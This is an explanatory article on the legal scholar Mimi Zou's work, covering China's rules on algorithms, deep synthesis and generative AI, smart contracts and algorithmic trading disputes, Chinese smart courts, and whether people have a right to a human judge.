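# Mimi Zou on Chinese AI law and regulation

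## Mimi Zou's career and the Chinese rules she studies

Mimi Zou is an Australian legal scholar and barrister who works on contract law, Chinese law and the regulation of new technology. She has taught and advised on law in Britain, Hong Kong and Australia. Her main work on AI in China is *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (2025), written with Lu Zhang of China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. It is a study of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), which China applied to public chatbots and image generators from August 2023. Zou and Zhang wrote it because the European Union's AI Act had taken most of the world's attention, even though China had binding rules for common uses of AI first. Zou speaks Mandarin and Cantonese and draws on Chinese scholarship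 about the rules, which makes her work useful to readers who can't follow the Chinese debate.

### From labour law to AI

Zou started out in labour law. She took degrees in economics and law at the University of Sydney, finished a doctorate at Oxford in 2014, and then taught for three years at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Her early articles are mostly about people in weak positions at work, such as temporary migrants and Chinese employees in collective disputes. The first works on technology in the publication list on UNSW's *Professor Mimi Zou* are about labour problems. In 2017 she wrote about how Chinese law should classify ride-hailing drivers, and in 2018 about why employees should not "friend" their employer on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. She has continued to write on the subject, including a 2025 article with a co-author on food delivery platforms in China.

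She worked more on contract law at Oxford, where she was Fellow in Chinese Commercial Law at St Hugh's College from 2017 to 2020. This was the university's first academic post in Chinese law, and according to King's College London's *Mimi Zou*, the job included developing the subject there as a new field. She published an introduction to Chinese contract law in 2018 and a second book in 2020, when China adopted its Civil Code. In a 2019 chapter on cryptocurrencies in China, whose title includes "Innovation without Authorisation?", she examined how Chinese regulators respond to a technology that arrives before the rules for it, as she later did with AI. At Oxford she also founded the Deep Tech Dispute Resolution Lab, a research group of lawyers and computer scientists.

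She moved to the University of Reading in 2020 and to a chair in commercial law at Exeter in 2022. For much of this period she also ran the China practice of an international law firm, Seven Pillars Law, and was a director of Deriskly, an AI company she had co-founded out of Oxford. In May 2024 she became head of the School of Private and Commercial Law at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, according to UNSW's *Mimi Zou appointed new Head of School* (2024).

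Zou has advised governments and international bodies. In Britain she sat on the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's expert body on responsible AI, and on a panel that advises the judiciary and the Ministry of Justice on data. She also worked with a World Bank task force on technology and access to justice, with a G7 task force on digital governance, and with UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that harmonises private law, on digital assets. In an interview with CIBEL, UNSW's research centre for Chinese business law, she recalled representing the UK at a forum on internet law at the invitation of Zhou Qiang, then president of China's Supreme People's Court. She has also held visiting posts at Tsinghua and Peking universities. But her CV lists no role at any of the Chinese agencies that write the AI rules, so her account of those rules is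 best read as that of a well-informed outsider.

Two large edited books date from Zou's years at UNSW. *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law*, edited by Zou, Cristina Poncibò, Martin Ebers and Ryan Calo, appeared online on 8 August 2025. Its ninth chapter, *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative AI* (2025), is closely related to the Zou and Zhang article, but Zhang is the first author. In *Book Review*, Bell (2025), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, praised the 26-chapter handbook as "more discursive than it is dogmatic" and recommended it to fellow judges, while noting that some of the regulations in it had changed since publication. The review ran in UNSW's own law journal, in an issue that also carried an article by Zou.

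The other book is an article-by-article commentary on the EU's AI Act, which she edited with Ebers. It runs to about 1,400 pages, and the bookseller Schweitzer listed it, under the title *Artificial Intelligence Act*, as due in about November 2026.

Sources disagree on Zou's present position. Her CV, published by her barristers' chambers in Tenth Floor Chambers' *Mimi Zou*, dates the UNSW headship from 2024 to 2026 and gives her occupation from 2026 as barrister. The chambers' own profile lists her as a "reader" from June 2026, which in New South Wales means a barrister in the first, supervised period of practice. UNSW's *Faculty Leadership* still lists her as head of school, as does a profile published on 19 June by Global Australians (2026), a network for Australians abroad. The CV is the better guide, because her UNSW profile mentions admission to the bar of England and Wales but not to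 that of New South Wales, and so probably predates her call in Sydney. The CV lists no other UNSW post after the headship, so it is unclear whether she keeps a professorship.

That CV also gets two co-authors' names wrong. It lists "L Wang" instead of Lu Zhang for the article on China's generative AI rules, and "M Cheung" instead of May Fong Cheong for a 2025 article on algorithmic contracts. The published versions give the correct names. Zhang works in a school of journalism and communication, which may partly explain how much of the joint article is about the control of information.

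### How China makes technology rules

Laws rank highest among Chinese legal instruments, and the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its standing committee passes them. The most important laws for AI are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank next. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank below those. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* gives a simpler account, in which China regulates technology companies for security, privacy and competition, and each area has one leading law with a set of regulations under it.

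Most of China's AI rules so far rank low in the legal hierarchy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, leads the work on them. The CAC usually adopts a text, and other ministries agree to it and sign the order.

Zou and Zhang call these instruments "administrative regulations", which is common but loose in English. In strict Chinese usage, that term refers only to the State Council's regulations. An English-language database of Chinese law classifies the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms as a "departmental rule" (China Justice Observer, *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services*, 2022) and puts the 2022 rules on deep synthesis in the same class.

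A rule's rank limits what it can do. Article 2 of the 2021 rules, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, gives precedence to any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise. Under Article 31, where no higher-ranking instrument sets a penalty, regulators can fine a company at most 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, which is negligible for ByteDance. The same article also lets them order a company to suspend updates to a service, which would hurt much more.

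In return, the regulators can act quickly, whereas a national law can take several years. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a first draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. According to the official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the CAC adopted the measures at a meeting on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed. The order is dated 10 July, the final version became public on 13 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Zou and Zhang put the time from draft to final text at three months. Judging by the dates, getting six other ministries and agencies to sign may have taken much of that time.

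National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes the cybersecurity and AI safety standards that fill in the detail of the rules. Where a rule requires a company to assess the security of its AI service, TC260 sets out what a proper assessment involves. TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, dated 29 February 2024, is the main such standard for the Interim Measures. It covers training data, the model, security measures and how to assess them.

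It can be hard to tell how binding such a document is. Zou and Zhang describe this one as a set of "mandatory technical standards", but TC260 issued it as a committee "technical document", which ranks below a compulsory national standard. In practice the difference may be small. Zou and Zhang explain that companies use the document for the assessments the Interim Measures require, and that officials refer to it when they judge a service. A company would therefore be taking a risk by ignoring it.

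### What "interim" means

Companies can tell from the word "interim" (*zanxing* in Chinese) that the rules are provisional and may be replaced, but not when, since the Interim Measures have no expiry date. Zou and Zhang read the label as a sign of regulatory experiment, in which officials try an approach in a low-ranking instrument, see how companies and agencies cope, and only then consider putting it into a higher-ranking one. They call this process "iterative", a term they take from Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy.

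China's rules on labelling AI-generated content also began as voluntary guidelines, which TC260 published ten days after the Interim Measures took effect. A little over a year later, in September 2024, the CAC published drafts of a regulation and a mandatory standard on the same subject. Zou and Zhang argue that voluntary guidelines let regulators find out what companies will adopt before imposing binding requirements.

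This process could end in a national law. In June 2023, the State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plan, a month before the interim rules for generative AI were final. Zou and Zhang acknowledge that trial rules pile up and overlap in the meantime. Companies also have to build their products around requirements that officials have more or less said they may change.

### The three sets of rules

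The first set is the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions. The CAC issued them with the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator, in an order dated 31 December 2021. Xinhua's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022) reported the announcement on 4 January 2022, which is why some sources date the provisions to 2022. They took effect on 1 March 2022. They govern the algorithms that select and rank what people see online, and their definition also covers algorithms that generate content or assign work, for instance to delivery drivers.

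The Deep Synthesis Regulations followed within a year. The CAC and the ministries for industry and public security issued them in an order dated 25 November 2022, published them on 11 December and brought them into force on 10 January 2023. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that algorithms produce or alter, including what English speakers call deepfakes, a word the Chinese regulators avoided. The definition of deep synthesis in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) already includes question-and-answer dialogue, although the order is dated five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

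The CAC then issued the Interim Measures in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the education ministry and the science and technology ministry. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They don't cover research or a company's internal use of the technology, as long as the public gets no service. Zou and Zhang describe them as the world's first legally binding instrument aimed specifically at generative AI, though the two earlier sets of Chinese rules already covered some of the same subjects.

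### Vertical and horizontal regulation

Scholars call this way of regulating AI vertical. Each vertical rule governs one technology or one use of it, so a country has separate instruments for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and so on. Under a horizontal approach, a single law covers nearly all AI and sorts systems by a general test, usually risk. The EU's AI Act is the standard example. Qiheng Chen, in The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, also classes all three Chinese instruments as vertical and explains each as a response to a gap that fast-changing technology had opened.

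The main argument for vertical rules is speed. Regulators can write rules for a new product in months without changing the rules for anything else. A horizontal law takes longer to pass, and its categories may not fit what engineers build next. EU lawmakers, for example, had to add a separate category for general-purpose models after chatbots became popular in the middle of the negotiations. But a horizontal law gives companies one text to read and leaves fewer gaps between instruments.

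Neither China nor the EU fits its label perfectly. The EU's extra category is a vertical piece inside a horizontal law. China's Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions cover so many kinds of algorithm that they come close to a general statute for online platforms. The three sets of Chinese rules also overlap. A company that runs a public chatbot in China can fall under all three, because it uses an algorithm that generates content, produces synthetic text and offers generative AI to the public.

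## Smart contracts, Chinese smart courts and human judges: her work from 2019 to 2025

Before Zou wrote about generative AI, she studied contracts that run as computer code and courts that use software to handle cases. She saw uses for both, but argued that code can't do everything a contract does and, later, that AI shouldn't replace judges.

### Code and the other forces on a contract

A smart contract is a program that carries out agreed steps automatically. The best-known kind runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep together and no single party can easily change. If two companies agree that one will pay the other after delivery, the program releases the money once it receives proof that the goods arrived. No bank or court has to act, and neither company can easily stop it.

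In *Code: And Other Laws of Blockchain* (2020), a review of two books, Zou disagreed with some enthusiasts who thought this would make much of contract law unnecessary. In *Blockchain and the Law*, Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright describe a system of rules that blockchains create and enforce independently of the state. Kevin Werbach, in *The Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust*, argues that the technology still needs law and that its users still have to trust someone. Zou is closer to Werbach. She complains that De Filippi and Wright set code against law, when a smart contract is subject to both.

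Her framework comes from Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar who argued that four forces limit what people do: law, social norms, the market and "architecture", which means code when people are online. Each can strengthen or weaken the others. In her account of smart contracts, Zou treats the relationship between the parties as the norms and their economic deal as the market.

She then draws on research into how people treat ordinary contracts. Stewart Macaulay distinguished the written "paper deal" from the "real deal" the parties live by. Karen Levy pointed out that people write vague terms on purpose, include terms they suspect no court would enforce, and overlook breaches. A program that enforces every term exactly leaves little room for these practices.

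Zou's example is a tenant five years into a ten-year commercial lease who can't pay the rent on time because her business is struggling. Under a paper lease, the landlord could enforce the terms straight away. But enforcement costs money, and the landlord may want to keep a tenant who has stayed five years. So the landlord accepts late payment, or even waives the rent for a few months, and the two may trust each other more afterwards. If the lease is a smart contract and the rent isn't paid by the due date, the program automatically applies whatever penalty the parties wrote into it five years earlier. Zou concludes that under a smart contract the parties couldn't choose to overlook the missed payment.

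That is a little too strong, because programmers could add a function that lets the landlord defer a payment. De Filippi and Wright also suggest making such contracts less rigid with human "oracles", people who feed outside information into the program. But then a person is making the decision again, which defeats much of the purpose of the code. The parties would also have to think of this when they signed, and Zou doubts that they could write every possible outcome of a deal into code in advance.

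She also discusses The DAO, an investment fund made up of smart contracts. Weeks after its launch, an attacker exploited flaws in the code and took more than a third of the money. The withdrawals were valid under the code's own rules. Users got the money back only because a core group of developers led a change to the underlying blockchain, which most of the computers running it adopted. Users who thought they didn't have to trust anyone had therefore been relying on those developers.

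Zou therefore expects hybrids that combine a traditional contract with a program. She compares the law to insurance, an idea she takes from the contract scholar Hugh Collins. The parties may hardly think about the law while things go well, but they can still go to court after the code has run. Her evidence comes almost entirely from ordinary contracts, though, and she ends by calling for field studies of smart ones.

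### The Oxford lab's advice on English law

Zou's research group at Oxford had already applied similar thinking to English law. Oxford Law Faculty's *Deep Tech Dispute Resolution Lab* lists her and Mark Beer, a visiting fellow at the university's business school, as the group's leaders. In 2019 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which works on how English private law applies to new technology, was preparing a legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The taskforce asked when a smart contract is legally binding.

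The Deep Tech Dispute Resolution Lab's *Submission to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consultation on the status of cryptoassets* argues that the usual tests for a contract, such as offer, acceptance and the intention to create legal relations, still work. A private key (the secret code that authorises a blockchain transaction) can count as a signature, although it can be stolen. Parties who hide their identities can also make a contract, but it is unclear how a court would collect damages from someone nobody can identify.

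Interpretation is harder. A bug can make seemingly precise code produce a result that neither party wanted, and the code may not match the written agreement that goes with it. The lab discussed the legal scholar Sarah Green's "reasonable coder" test. A court would first work out from the parties' discussions what they wanted the code to do, then ask what a reasonable coder who knew this would take the code to mean. The lab doubted that courts could readily adopt the test and suggested legislative guidelines instead.

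The lab also raised further issues to settle, including who is liable when an oracle supplies wrong data, for instance by reporting a delivery that never happened. Another was remedies, which the consultation didn't examine and the lab thought too important to leave out. It also wanted later discussion of how to divide risk among developers and other market participants, and of ways to settle disputes within smart contracts themselves. Even so, it believed that English law could deal with many of the issues "without substantial legislative intervention".

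### Trades at 250 times the market price

Singapore's courts soon had to decide how the law applies to automated trades that go badly wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with fully automated software. In 2017 Quoine failed to update some critical systems, so its quoting program could no longer get outside market data, and the orders on the exchange thinned out. B2C2's software then made 13 trades, selling cryptocurrency to two other users at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued.

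Quoine relied mainly on the doctrine of mistake, which lets a court undo some contracts that rest on an error. It lost at trial and, by a majority, in the Court of Appeal in 2020. Cheong and Zou (2025) explain the majority's reasoning in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly or have safeguards against abnormal trades. The majority held that this was an error about the circumstances of the contract, whereas the common law requires an error about its terms. The majority also had to decide whose knowledge mattered, because software has no knowledge of its own. It considered what the programmer knew from the writing of the program up to the trades, and found no evidence that B2C2's programmer knew of the buyers' error or set out to exploit one.

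Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, asked instead what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood from the circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that a computer system had broken down, so Mance would have allowed the trades to be reversed. Harsimar Dhanoa, one of the commentators Cheong and Zou discuss, objects to the focus on the programmer for a different reason, arguing that a company that chooses and uses an algorithm is more like a client with a lawyer, so courts should look at what the company knew.

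Cheong and Zou have less trouble with the majority's approach when software, like B2C2's, is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. They worry mainly about machine learning. The programmer of a machine-learning system may not know how it will behave, the company that uses it may have bought it from someone else, and the customer sees only a screen. A court that asks whether the programmer knew of a mistake may therefore find no such knowledge.

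Cheong and Zou turn to unconscionability, which gives relief against grossly unfair dealing. The older, judge-made version has a similar weakness. In Australia the weaker party must have a special disadvantage that the stronger party knew about and exploited, and the courts disagree on how much knowledge that takes. Singapore requires a physical, mental or emotional "infirmity", a term that does not easily fit a customer facing an opaque pricing system. Cheong and Zou propose that courts ask whether a company ought to have known that its system would leave a whole class of users unable to protect themselves.

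They see more promise in section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, which bans unconscionable conduct in trade or commerce and can apply to a "system of conduct" even if nobody identifies a particular victim. In *Productivity Partners* (2024), Australia's High Court applied it to a college whose online students borrowed from the government to pay their fees. The college had removed two checks that protected students from misconduct by course advisers and from unsuitable enrolments. It knew the risks, and its profits rose with enrolments. Judges inferred its intention from the way it had changed the system.

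Cheong and Zou apply this to a travel insurer whose AI sets prices using travel warnings, weather and social media, and may quote two different prices for identical data. Under section 21, a court could hold the insurer responsible for running this system without safeguards, even if no employee meant to overcharge anyone. The court could also examine what happened after the sale, such as automatic renewals.

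American courts look at a narrower period, considering only whether a contract was unconscionable when the parties made it. But they often use a sliding scale, on which very harsh terms make up for weak evidence of unfair bargaining. In one Californian case, a 200 per cent interest rate on a $99,000 loan was so harsh that the court required only slight evidence of unfair bargaining.

The statutory route suits the insurance customer better than the companies in *Quoine*. Quoine and B2C2 were both professional market-makers, the fault lay in Quoine's own systems, and the court found no plan to exploit anyone. Cheong and Zou think the statutory route is most promising for dealings between businesses and consumers. Mance's reading of the law of mistake would probably help professional traders more when their trading systems malfunction.

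### China's smart courts

Zou's writing on Chinese courts dates from the first weeks of the pandemic, when Britain was preparing to hold more hearings by phone and video. In *Virtual Justice in the Time of COVID-19* (2020), she cited China as a country that had already built the technology. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest, had proposed "smart courts" in 2015 and since directed courts at every level to create them.

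By February 2020 its website, China Judgments Online, held more than 81.5 million judgments and other court documents, which Zou described as the largest such collection in the world. A central data platform connected all of the country's courts, around 3,520, along with 9,277 tribunals and 39 maritime courts. Three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, could handle a case entirely online from filing to appeal, though parties could ask to do any part in person. People could also use a "mobile court" on WeChat, where they proved their identity by facial recognition, sent the judge text and audio messages, uploaded evidence and signed settlements.

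AI had a fairly modest part in this. The internet courts were testing it to transcribe hearings, give legal information and help judges with simple cases. A bot at the Beijing court told people, among other things, whether they had come to the right court.

Zou presented the programme as a way to make courts more open and accountable and, "most importantly", to increase public trust, but she gave no evidence that it had achieved these aims. Her reading was common at the time. Chen and Li (2020), in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, also described the online publication of millions of cases as part of a move towards transparency.

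Later writing is more sceptical. The China Story's *Smart Courts* describes how the Chinese state sees technology almost as a "cheat code" for skipping the slow work of structural reform. Papagianneas (2023) investigated which notions of fairness drive and justify the smart court reforms.

The courts still published almost 11 million judgments in 2025, up 13.3 per cent on the year before, according to Zhu (2026) in *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report, Part II*. The website opened in 2013, so Zou's total averages about 12 million documents a year, more than were published in 2025. Caseloads have meanwhile grown. The Supreme People's Court's annual report to the national legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), counts 36.2 million trial and enforcement cases concluded in 2025. That is about three published judgments for every ten cases, although many enforcement cases would produce no judgment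 to publish.

The same technology has made judges more visible to their superiors. Zhu reports that a newer unified platform allows supervision of each case from start to finish. A question-and-answer service for the courts recorded more than 890,000 responses, most of which the public can't see. In 2020, Zou listed supervision of judges among the reform's purposes, but she treated it and public openness as parts of one policy. Supervision can exist without openness, since a court can report everything to its superiors and still publish only some of its judgments.

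The Supreme People's Court's position is that AI may assist judges but not replace them. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated this to the national legislature on 9 March 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), he called for steady and prudent development of AI for trials and said that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. The main text on the subject is a set of opinions the court issued in 2022. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice classes them as guidance and notes that China has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings. A later opinion, described in IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, concerns liability for harm from AI, not judges' use of it.

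Chinese courts now use AI for much more serious work than Zou described. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists tools that analyse the facts of a criminal case, check the evidence and propose a range of sentences. Training for the people who use them is neither mandatory nor systematic.

### The right to a human judge

Five years after her post on smart courts, Zou turned to AI that could decide cases by itself. In *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, Zou and Lefley (2025) ask whether people have a right to a human judge. Another version of the chapter, *AI in the Courtroom*, has the same abstract but lists only Ellen Lefley as author.

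Article 6 guarantees everyone a fair and public hearing, without undue delay, before an independent and impartial tribunal. It doesn't explicitly require the tribunal to be human, because states had no need to specify this when they drafted the Convention in 1950. Zou and Lefley address this gap by using human dignity as a principle for interpreting the Convention's other rights. In their view, dignity includes protection from dehumanisation. A person whose case goes to an AI may not really be heard, and receives neither human judgement nor empathy. They conclude that a "thicker" reading of Article 6, one that takes dignity into account, strongly suggests keeping human judges at the core of the process.

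Other lawyers reach a similar conclusion without relying so heavily on dignity. Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, argues that courts can't operate without a human element, based on the modern understanding of a fair trial. Farooqui (2026), in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, agrees with both works but criticizes them for not giving a step-by-step plan for putting the right into practice. Farooqui's framework has six elements, including final human authority and the ability to contest an AI tool's output.

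Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, gave a reason for doubt in May 2025, three months before the chapter appeared. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, suggested that people with personal injury claims might well prefer an AI to set their damages, because the principles are well established and fairly mechanical, and a human judge might take two years to reach much the same figure. A right of appeal to a human would make the option even more attractive.

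This is a serious difficulty for the argument from dignity, because Article 6 also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. An injured person who waits two years for money may not feel treated with dignity. Much depends on whether litigants can waive the right to a human judge. If the right exists to protect the litigant, forcing a human judge on someone who would rather have a quick answer seems odd. But one litigant's consent isn't enough if the right also protects the public's interest in how courts treat people.

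However, Vos thought that an AI probably isn't an independent and impartial tribunal under Article 6, though he could see both sides. He argued that machines lack human emotion and empathy, and that a court is the last resort for anyone challenging a government or a company. He, Zou and Lefley would probably agree on most cases, but his damages example is a reason to allow exceptions for routine claims, with a human judge available on appeal.

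Zou's enthusiasm for Chinese smart courts in 2020 is consistent with the later chapter, because she was describing AI that helped judges and litigants, while the chapter concerns AI that replaces the judge. Her standard for a good court did change, though. In 2020 she wrote about efficiency, access and openness. The chapter focuses on whether people are properly heard, which she hadn't asked about litigants who argue their cases by text message on WeChat.

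A busy judge who approves whatever the AI drafts is the harder case for both works. Under the Supreme People's Court's rule, that judge still bears full responsibility, so a human has formally decided the case. In *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a guide to AI agents in the courts, a Shenzhen court and its research partners warn that such systems could hollow out the core powers of judges. Vos similarly worries that checking the AI's advice in every case could take so long that judges simply endorse it. Keeping human judges "at the core" clearly rules out a robot judge, but it is less clear how much of the work a human judge has to do.

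## How Zou and Lu Zhang read China's AI rules of 2021 to 2023

Zou and Lu Zhang argue that Chinese officials wrote the Interim Measures to balance development and security. They use "development" to mean the growth of China's AI industry and the country's standing as an AI power. "Security" includes protecting data and networks, but they focus on content security, which means preventing illegal, false or politically harmful information. Some articles of the Measures lean towards development and others towards security. Zou and Lu Zhang see a constant concern about content across all three sets of rules.

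Some of Zou and Zhang's evidence comes from wording. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight, but policy statements about the rules consistently put development first. They also cite Liming Wang, a prominent Chinese legal scholar, who thinks the greatest danger for China is falling behind technologically. The Cyberspace Administration of China also put development first in its questions and answers on the rules, citing a Politburo meeting at which Xi Jinping called first for attention to general AI and an environment for innovation, and then for attention to risks. Word order is thin evidence, since officials can list an aim first and still neglect it. The changes officials made to their draft of the rules are stronger evidence.

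### The changes between April and July 2023

DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the April draft in English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The table compares the draft with the final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

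| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All public services, before launch | Only services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
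| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop and remove it, retrain with no deadline, and report it to the authorities |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | Warn, restrict, suspend or cut off users who break the law, and report them |
| Fines where no higher law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Zou and Lu Zhang cite the three-month rule as an example of a duty that officials dropped after the consultation. Officials dropped only the deadline, though, and Article 14 still lists retraining among the measures a company must take. The deadline mattered because, as Asia Society explains, it would have forced companies to adjust their models outside the normal development cycle and to keep supporting old ones. In exchange, officials added a duty for companies to report illegal content to the authorities.

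Zou and Lu Zhang also think the July text covers much less than the draft did. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applied to the research, development and use of generative AI products, and also to services for the public. But Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call this kind of translation misleading. They read the Chinese as a single condition, so that the draft covered developers and users of the technology only if they served the public. The Chinese sentence supports their reading, which implies that officials mostly clarified the scope in July.

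The clarification was still useful, because the draft did not say whether "the public" included a company that licensed a chatbot only for its own staff, a question Sun and Zeng had raised. The final text exempts internal use, which settles the question. Zou and Lu Zhang place this exemption in Article 3, but it is in the third paragraph of Article 2.

Zou and Lu Zhang also point to Article 1, which names the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis for the rules. They connect that law to China's plan for leadership and self-sufficiency in AI. The drafting history gives stronger support for this point than they do, because the April draft cited only the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. But the revision that added the progress law also added national security and the public interest to the purposes listed in Article 1, so officials became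 more explicit about these aims as well as about development.

Zou and Lu Zhang see the revisions as a sign that Chinese policy is less top-down than many outsiders assume, and that companies, academics and other ministries can influence it. Sun and Zeng give the example of seven Chinese scholars who had proposed limiting the security assessment to services that could actually shape public opinion. The July text included this limit, though that doesn't prove the scholars caused the change.

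Finally, Zou and Lu Zhang find the balance in how the rules separate technology from services. Chapter II of the Interim Measures mostly encourages innovation in algorithms, chips and computing resources, while Chapter III imposes duties on companies that serve the public. The idea is to leave engineers fairly free and supervise what reaches users. The separation isn't clean, since Chapter II also contains the binding duties on training data. Zou and Lu Zhang also quote the phrase "trial and error" in describing that chapter, but the phrase doesn't appear in the Measures.

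### One chatbot under three sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese company launches a free chatbot that answers questions, drafts social media posts and makes pictures.

The company first has to train a model or get one from someone else. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires the training data and any foundation model the product is built on to come from lawful sources. The company must not infringe intellectual property, and it needs consent or another legal ground to use personal information. If people label the data by hand, Article 8 requires the company to give them clear instructions and training, and to spot-check their work. Article 4 also requires the company to prevent discrimination at every stage, from choosing data to running the service.

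A company that builds on an open-source model may struggle to meet some of these duties. Sun and Zeng pointed out in their discussion of the draft that developers often release such models without fully disclosing the training data, and that many contributors may have modified a model in turn. The problem remains because the July text still requires the model to come from a lawful source.

Article 17 requires companies whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions. This very probably covers a chatbot that writes posts for a large number of people. In the translation by Toner and colleagues, Article 24 of the Provisions gives a company ten working days from the start of the service to submit details such as the type of algorithm and a self-assessment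 report, so on paper it can launch before filing. If the file is complete, officials have 30 working days to accept it and issue a number, which the company must display on its website or app.

The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions also give users the right to switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, delete the tags a company uses to profile them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. These rights extend to chatbots because the provisions cover algorithms that generate content, but they suit news feeds much better. Someone tired of celebrity videos can delete the tag that brings them up and keep using the feed, but switching off a chatbot's algorithm disables the whole chatbot. The provisions also require platforms to give prominence on front pages and in trending lists to information that fits "mainstream value orientations".

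Most of the rules on identity and labels come from the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), or Deep Synthesis Regulations. Article 9 requires companies to verify users' real identities, for instance by phone number or identity card. Zou and Lu Zhang list user identification among the duties in the Interim Measures, but the article requiring it was in the April draft, and officials removed it from the final text. This changed little for chatbot companies, because Article 9 still applied.

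Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires companies to label generated content according to the Deep Synthesis Regulations. Article 16 of those regulations requires a technical mark that doesn't interfere with use, such as information hidden in a picture's file. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the content might confuse or mislead the public. Zou and Lu Zhang object that the regulations don't define this confusion, and that a broad reading could affect everyday uses of AI. Article 17 lists examples, including chatbots that imitate people, cloned voices and swapped faces. But the list ends with any other service that generates or significantly alters information, so the broad reading they worry about is quite possible. Article 18 forbids anyone, including users, to remove or hide the labels.

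Suppose a user asks about a flood, and the chatbot invents a report that officials have concealed hundreds of deaths. Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids false and harmful information, along with content that incites subversion or separatism. Once the company discovers the report, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as retraining, and inform the authorities. The Deep Synthesis Regulations also require the company to review both what users type and what the model produces, and to keep a library of features for recognising illegal or "negative" content. If the false report has spread, the company must also act to dispel the rumour.

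If the user asked for the report in order to deceive people, the company must also act against the user by warning them, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the service, depending on the case. It must also keep records and report the matter. This duty is in the second paragraph of Article 14, although Zou and Lu Zhang attribute it to Article 10, which is mainly about explaining the service to users and protecting children from addiction. They also attribute the duty to handle complaints to Article 14 in one passage and, correctly, to Article 15 in others. The Interim Measures don't give a user who loses access a right of appeal, though Article 12 of the Deep Synthesis Regulations requires a channel for user appeals.

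### The chatbot company as content producer

Zou and Lu Zhang's main legal finding concerns Article 9, which makes AI service providers responsible as producers of online content. They say this is the first time Chinese regulations have done so.

Chinese internet law had usually treated content producers separately from the services that carry their content. If someone posts a libel on a social network, they are directly liable, but the network is liable only if it knew or should have known about it. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), in force since March 2020, have separate chapters for producers, platforms and users. Producers must not create or publish illegal content, which includes insults to national heroes and rumours that disturb social order. They must also take measures to avoid merely "adverse"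 content, such as exaggerated headlines and improper comments on disasters. Platforms manage what others produce by reviewing it, stopping its spread and handling complaints.

A chatbot company is both a content producer and a service provider. It is directly liable for what its model generates, and indirectly liable if it fails to stop unlawful content from spreading. Zou and Lu Zhang sort its duties by role, listing training data and labelling under content production, and complaints and algorithm filing under service provision. Their list of content production duties goes beyond the older idea of a content producer. The 2019 provisions set out what producers may publish, but their chapter on producers doesn't mention training data or labels. Article 9 also makes the company separately responsible for protecting personal information, because it handles personal data.

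Officials softened much of the April draft, giving companies more time and more lenient standards of accuracy, but they kept the rule that companies are responsible for what their products generate. Article 5 of the draft had made companies responsible as producers of this content. In July, officials replaced that wording with the established legal term from the 2019 provisions and added "in accordance with law". The rule's survival through the consultation is good evidence for Zou and Lu Zhang's view that content security is the constant concern.

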